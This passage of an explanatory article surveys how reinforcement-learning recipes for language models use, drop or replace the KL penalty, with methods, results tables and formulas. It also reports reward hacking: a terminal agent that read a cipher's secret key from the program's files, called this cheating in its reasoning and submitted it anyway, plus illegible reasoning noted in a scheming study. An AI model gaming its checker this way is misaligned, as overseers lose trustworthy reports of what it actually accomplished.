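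Rewarding correct answers by rule doesn't guarantee steady progress. On MATH, a harder set of problems, a policy trained without a KL penalty improved from 11.7% to 15.2% on the hardest fifth of the questions in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. Its accuracy on the easiest fifth kept rising during that decline. Ackermann and colleagues call this a form of reward hacking, but that stretches the term, since the policy still earned its reward by answering correctly.

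### Recipes that dropped the penalty

By 2025, some developers of reasoning models were leaving the penalty out. DAPO, a recipe for training a 32-billion-parameter model on competition math, omits it on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length will move far from its starting point anyway, so the restraint is unnecessary. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert quotes the developers of GLM-5, a 2026 model, as removing it "to accelerate RL improvement". He adds that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. The practice extends to very large models, as *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

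*TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative case because its developers tried training both with and without the penalty. They trained models to complete tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal, with automatic tests supplying the reward. Runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. A small KL penalty made the collapse less severe but lowered the reward overall, so they set β to 0. They give no figures for this comparison, so it is hard to judge how good the trade was. *Terminal-RSI* (2026), another recipe for terminal agents, also trains without a KL penalty, using PPO.

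In these runs, "collapse" means that the reward fell, whereas the 2019 sentiment policies had nearly perfect scores when they wrote gibberish. Ivison and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to numerical errors and long tasks, so the penalty was addressing a different problem from the one Ziegler and colleagues had.

Training without the penalty also didn't seem to damage related skills. The 9-billion-parameter model improved from 44.0% to 53.5% on a test of fixing bugs in real software, and from 73.3% to 91.1% on competition math, although it wasn't trained on tasks from either test.

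In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) studied why a penalty can lower the reward even when the reward is sound. They taught a very small GPT-2, with 85 million parameters, to add numbers of up to seven digits by writing out each step, then used reinforcement learning to extend it to eight digits. Success depended on a few "critical tokens", where the model had to handle the extra digit but tended to treat the number as shorter. With an ordinary KL penalty, the probability of the right choice at these tokens often rose and then fell back to its original level.

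Their remedy multiplies the penalty on each token by a power of the original model's certainty:

certainty = (H_max − H) / H_max

H is the entropy of the original model's prediction for that token, and H_max is the largest value it could have. Suppose there are 20 possible characters. If the original model puts all its probability on one, the certainty is 1 and the penalty applies in full. If it splits its probability equally between two, the certainty is 0.77, and raising that to the tenth power leaves only 7% of the penalty. The policy learned considerably better with the penalty scaled this way. The experiment is tiny, but it shows that the penalty hinders the very changes the policy needs to make.

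Other recipes kept the KL penalty. DeepSeek's 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1, the open model that made this kind of training popular, gives a coefficient of 0.001, which is 30 times smaller than the lowest value Ziegler and colleagues used for summaries. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so after the first 400 steps the penalty no longer measured distance from the original model.

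### Did unreadable text return?

DAPO trained without the KL penalty and saw some gibberish and repeated words in very long responses. It traced the problem to the usual loss, which averages over each response before averaging over the batch. This gives a token in a 10,000-token response a tenth of the weight of one in a 1,000-token response, so bad stretches in long responses had little effect on training. DAPO fixed this by giving every token the same weight, without bringing back the penalty.

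The better-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, with rewards for correct answers and for a simple format. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for the share of words in the right language, even though this slightly reduced performance.

R1-Zero mixed languages even though its training included a KL penalty, with the same coefficient of 0.001. Suppose the reference model would switch languages at some point in one response out of 100. As with the unusual plans in the last section, a policy that always switches adds only about 4.6 nats to the KL divergence over the whole response. At a β of 0.001, the penalty is about 0.005, negligible next to the reward for a correct answer. A much larger coefficient might have prevented the mixing, but the starting model had learned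 from both languages, so penalizing divergence from it is an odd way to get responses in one language.

Later models sometimes produce stranger text. In a 2025 study of scheming, Apollo Research and OpenAI published reasoning from OpenAI's o3 that repeatedly uses ordinary words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "marinade" where they make little sense. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) examined 14 reasoning models and found that many wrote partly illegible reasoning and then gave a readable answer. OpenAI hasn't published o3's training recipe, and nobody has compared otherwise identical large models with and without a penalty, so the evidence doesn't show that the lack of a penalty caused these cases.

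A simpler explanation for all of these cases is that a program that checks only the final answer gives the same reward whether the reasoning before it is clear or jumbled. The reasoning still has to lead to the right answer, which probably rules out giving the same fixed string for every prompt, but it doesn't have to make sense to a person. The final answers stay readable because the checker must be able to read them, and because developers usually train on them in other ways too.

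Checkers also have flaws, and a policy can exploit them while writing good English. When Ivison and colleagues had another language model audit their original 14,601 tasks, it labeled 76% as having tests that were too weak, 11% as leaking the answer, and only 8% as clean. They then repaired most of the tasks. In a small check of their trained model on a separate benchmark, they found two clear cases of cheating, both of which failed the benchmark's tests. In one, the model was supposed to break a cipher but instead imported the secret key from the program's own files. It called this cheating in its reasoning and submitted the solution anyway.

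### What else keeps the policy near its start

A reward of 0 or 1 limits drift in a way that the sentiment score did not. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 20% of the time. A policy that writes only correct solutions, in the same proportions as the reference model, earns the maximum reward with a KL divergence from the reference model of just log 5, or 1.6 nats. Even if the reference model succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts, the divergence is 6.9 nats.

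Training then has little left to improve. Many of these recipes use GRPO, a relative of PPO that samples a group of answers to the same question and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If two answers out of eight are correct, the correct ones get 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and the others get −0.25. If all eight are correct, every answer gets 0 and the policy learns nothing from that question. With the Amazon-review classifier, by contrast, there was nearly always a higher score to reach.

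Training on the policy's own samples also favors small changes. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026), as reported by Lambert, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates a fixed set of answers. Among the many ways to do well on a new task, reinforcement learning tended to find those with a low KL divergence from the original model. The higher this divergence, the more a model forgot of its earlier skills (R² = 0.96). Training on the model's own outputs accounted for the whole difference between the two methods, while pushing down the probability of bad answers had no noticeable effect.

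This is plausible because of how the updates work. Reinforcement learning can only raise the probability of answers that the model already sometimes writes. A fixed dataset may contain many solutions that the model would never have written, and imitating them can change the model a great deal at once. In another study that Lambert cites, models learned to navigate streets with directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%.

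None of this guarantees that a policy will stay close to the original model without the penalty. The sentiment policies of 2019 also learned only from their own samples, and they ended up writing about sound that "flowed instantly". Small steps keep a policy close only if the reward stops favoring further changes once the policy does the task well. Lambert gives an example of a healthy run, in which a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on checkable answers with no KL penalty (β = 0). Over about a million responses, the reward climbed while the divergence from the original model rose and then fluctuated. The developers still measured the divergence, because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

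### Limits on drift from the sampling model

Lambert argues that for agents, the main drift to watch is now between the policy and the model that generated the samples. The two should be the same, but in practice they differ. To save time, one set of machines generates text while another updates the policy, so the samples may come from a version several updates old. The two sets also run different software, which calculates slightly different probabilities from the same weights. These differences add up over a task with 20 or more turns. Ivison and colleagues saw instability increase after 10 turns, but saw none in pilot runs with fewer than five.

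PPO's limit looks at the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. Ivison and colleagues replaced it with a method called DPPO, which looks at something closer to the difference and ignores tokens where it exceeds 0.1:

| Sampling model | Current policy | Ratio | Difference | PPO with a 20% limit | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 5.0 | 0.0004 | Too far | Keeps the token |
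| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.15 | Within the limit | Ignores the token |

The first change is trivial because the token remains extremely rare, even though its ratio is huge. The second shifts 15% of the probability to other tokens. According to Lambert, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 have similar rules that ignore tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two models.

These limits protect the calculation of each update, but they don't protect against a bad reward as a penalty toward the reference model does. If a checker has a flaw, a policy trained with DPPO can still learn to exploit it through many small, accurate updates, because the method doesn't penalize the policy's total drift from the reference model.

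Some losses fall between the two. Ackermann and colleagues list Kimi among the projects that kept a KL penalty for stability, while Lambert says that Kimi uses none. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, offer a way to reconcile them. In their analysis, Moonshot AI's 2025 models learned by minimizing a squared error, which we can write as

( r(x, y) − b(x) − β log( π(y|x) / πₜ(y|x) ) )²

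Here πₜ is the latest policy, which generated the samples, and b(x) is a baseline such as the average reward. With a well-chosen b(x), the error is 0 for the policy proportional to πₜ · exp(r/β), which is the best policy under a KL penalty measured from πₜ. The loss therefore pulls the model toward the latest policy instead of a fixed reference model.

### Moving the reference model

Huang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for reference resets like DeepSeek's, even when the reward is perfect. They define the original model's coverage as how often it writes a best possible answer. In a case they construct, this coverage is at least one in six, yet they prove that simple reinforcement learning first drives the probability of a best answer almost to zero while the average reward rises. Recovering takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the accuracy required, and a KL penalty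 toward the original model doesn't prevent this.

The cause is how the updates are weighted. In the simplest kind of policy, each answer gets a push equal to its probability times its reward above the average. Suppose the best answer has a probability of 1/6 and a reward of 1, a slightly worse one has a probability of 1/2 and a reward of 0.9, and the rest have a reward of 0. The average is 0.62, so the best answer gets a push of 0.06, while the slightly worse one gets a larger push of 0.14 because it is more common.

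A stronger penalty would keep the best answer in play, but it would also hold the policy back. Resets avoid this choice. If training reaches the best policy in each stage, the gap to the highest possible reward after t stages is at most

β · log C / t

where C is 6 if the original model gives a best answer one time in six. To get within 0.01 of the maximum in a single stage, the formula calls for a β of 0.0056. With a β of 1, 180 stages achieve the same, and each of them is an easy problem because the policy stays close to its current reference. Huang and colleagues show that the stages can be somewhat inexact and still work, although their full guarantees cover only simplified policies.

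In the summarization experiment described earlier, resets beat every fixed β, even though they look dangerous with a flawed reward because enough of them lead the policy to whatever scores highest. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this result to where the policy ends each stage. After the reward levels off, the policy settles into a region where small changes to its weights barely affect the score. The reward model's predictions agree better with the gold model there, so the next stage starts from a point where the reward is more accurate.

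### Gradient regularization

Ackermann and colleagues turned this explanation into a method. Two nearly identical answers should have nearly the same quality, so if the score changes sharply between them, the reward model is probably wrong about at least one. They therefore penalize sharpness directly and maximize

E[ r(x, y) ] − γ ‖∇E[ r(x, y) ]‖²

The second term contains the squared length of the gradient, which measures how strongly the average score responds to small changes in the policy's weights. The coefficient γ sets how much this term counts. To estimate the term's effect, the training program computes the gradient, moves the weights a small step along it, and computes the gradient again on the same samples. In one experiment, this raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds it took to generate the samples.

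The table compares the method with the alternatives. The first three rows extend the earlier table of win rates on general instructions, and the others give accuracy on GSM8K:

| Task and model size | KL penalty | Reference resets | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5 billion | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, 1.5 billion | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3 billion | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |
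| Math with a rule, 1.5 billion | 72.4% | – | 75.7% |
| Math with a judge, 1.5 billion | 55.5% | – | 67.8% |

Gradient regularization did best in every row without any penalty toward a reference model. Resets had helped a lot with summaries, but with instructions they did no better than an ordinary KL penalty, so their advantage may depend on the task.

The theory behind the method assumes that outputs vary continuously, but text is discrete. The method also does not protect against scoring errors that are broad and flat. If a judge gives full marks to any answer containing a certain phrase, small changes to such answers don't change the score, so the method does not steer the policy away from them. The largest policy in these experiments had 3 billion parameters, and it is not yet known whether the results hold for models hundreds of times larger.

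### When the reward is still a learned model

The penalty is still standard when the score comes from a reward model trained on preferences. Lambert describes the usual β as small and fixed, and the Allen Institute for AI's open training code, for example, uses 0.05. Ivison and colleagues built on the same code but set β to 0 for terminal tasks. Ackermann and colleagues also link the move away from the penalty to rule-based rewards, and warn that omitting it risks reward hacking when a reward model or a language-model judge scores the output.

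The largest developers often train one model on both kinds of reward, but companies with closed models seldom publish their settings. DeepSeek described its approach for DeepSeek-R1. The final round of training took 1,700 steps and used learned preference rewards only in the last 400, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek also applied a KL penalty, but its coefficient was only 0.001, so the developers evidently relied more on keeping the preference training short.
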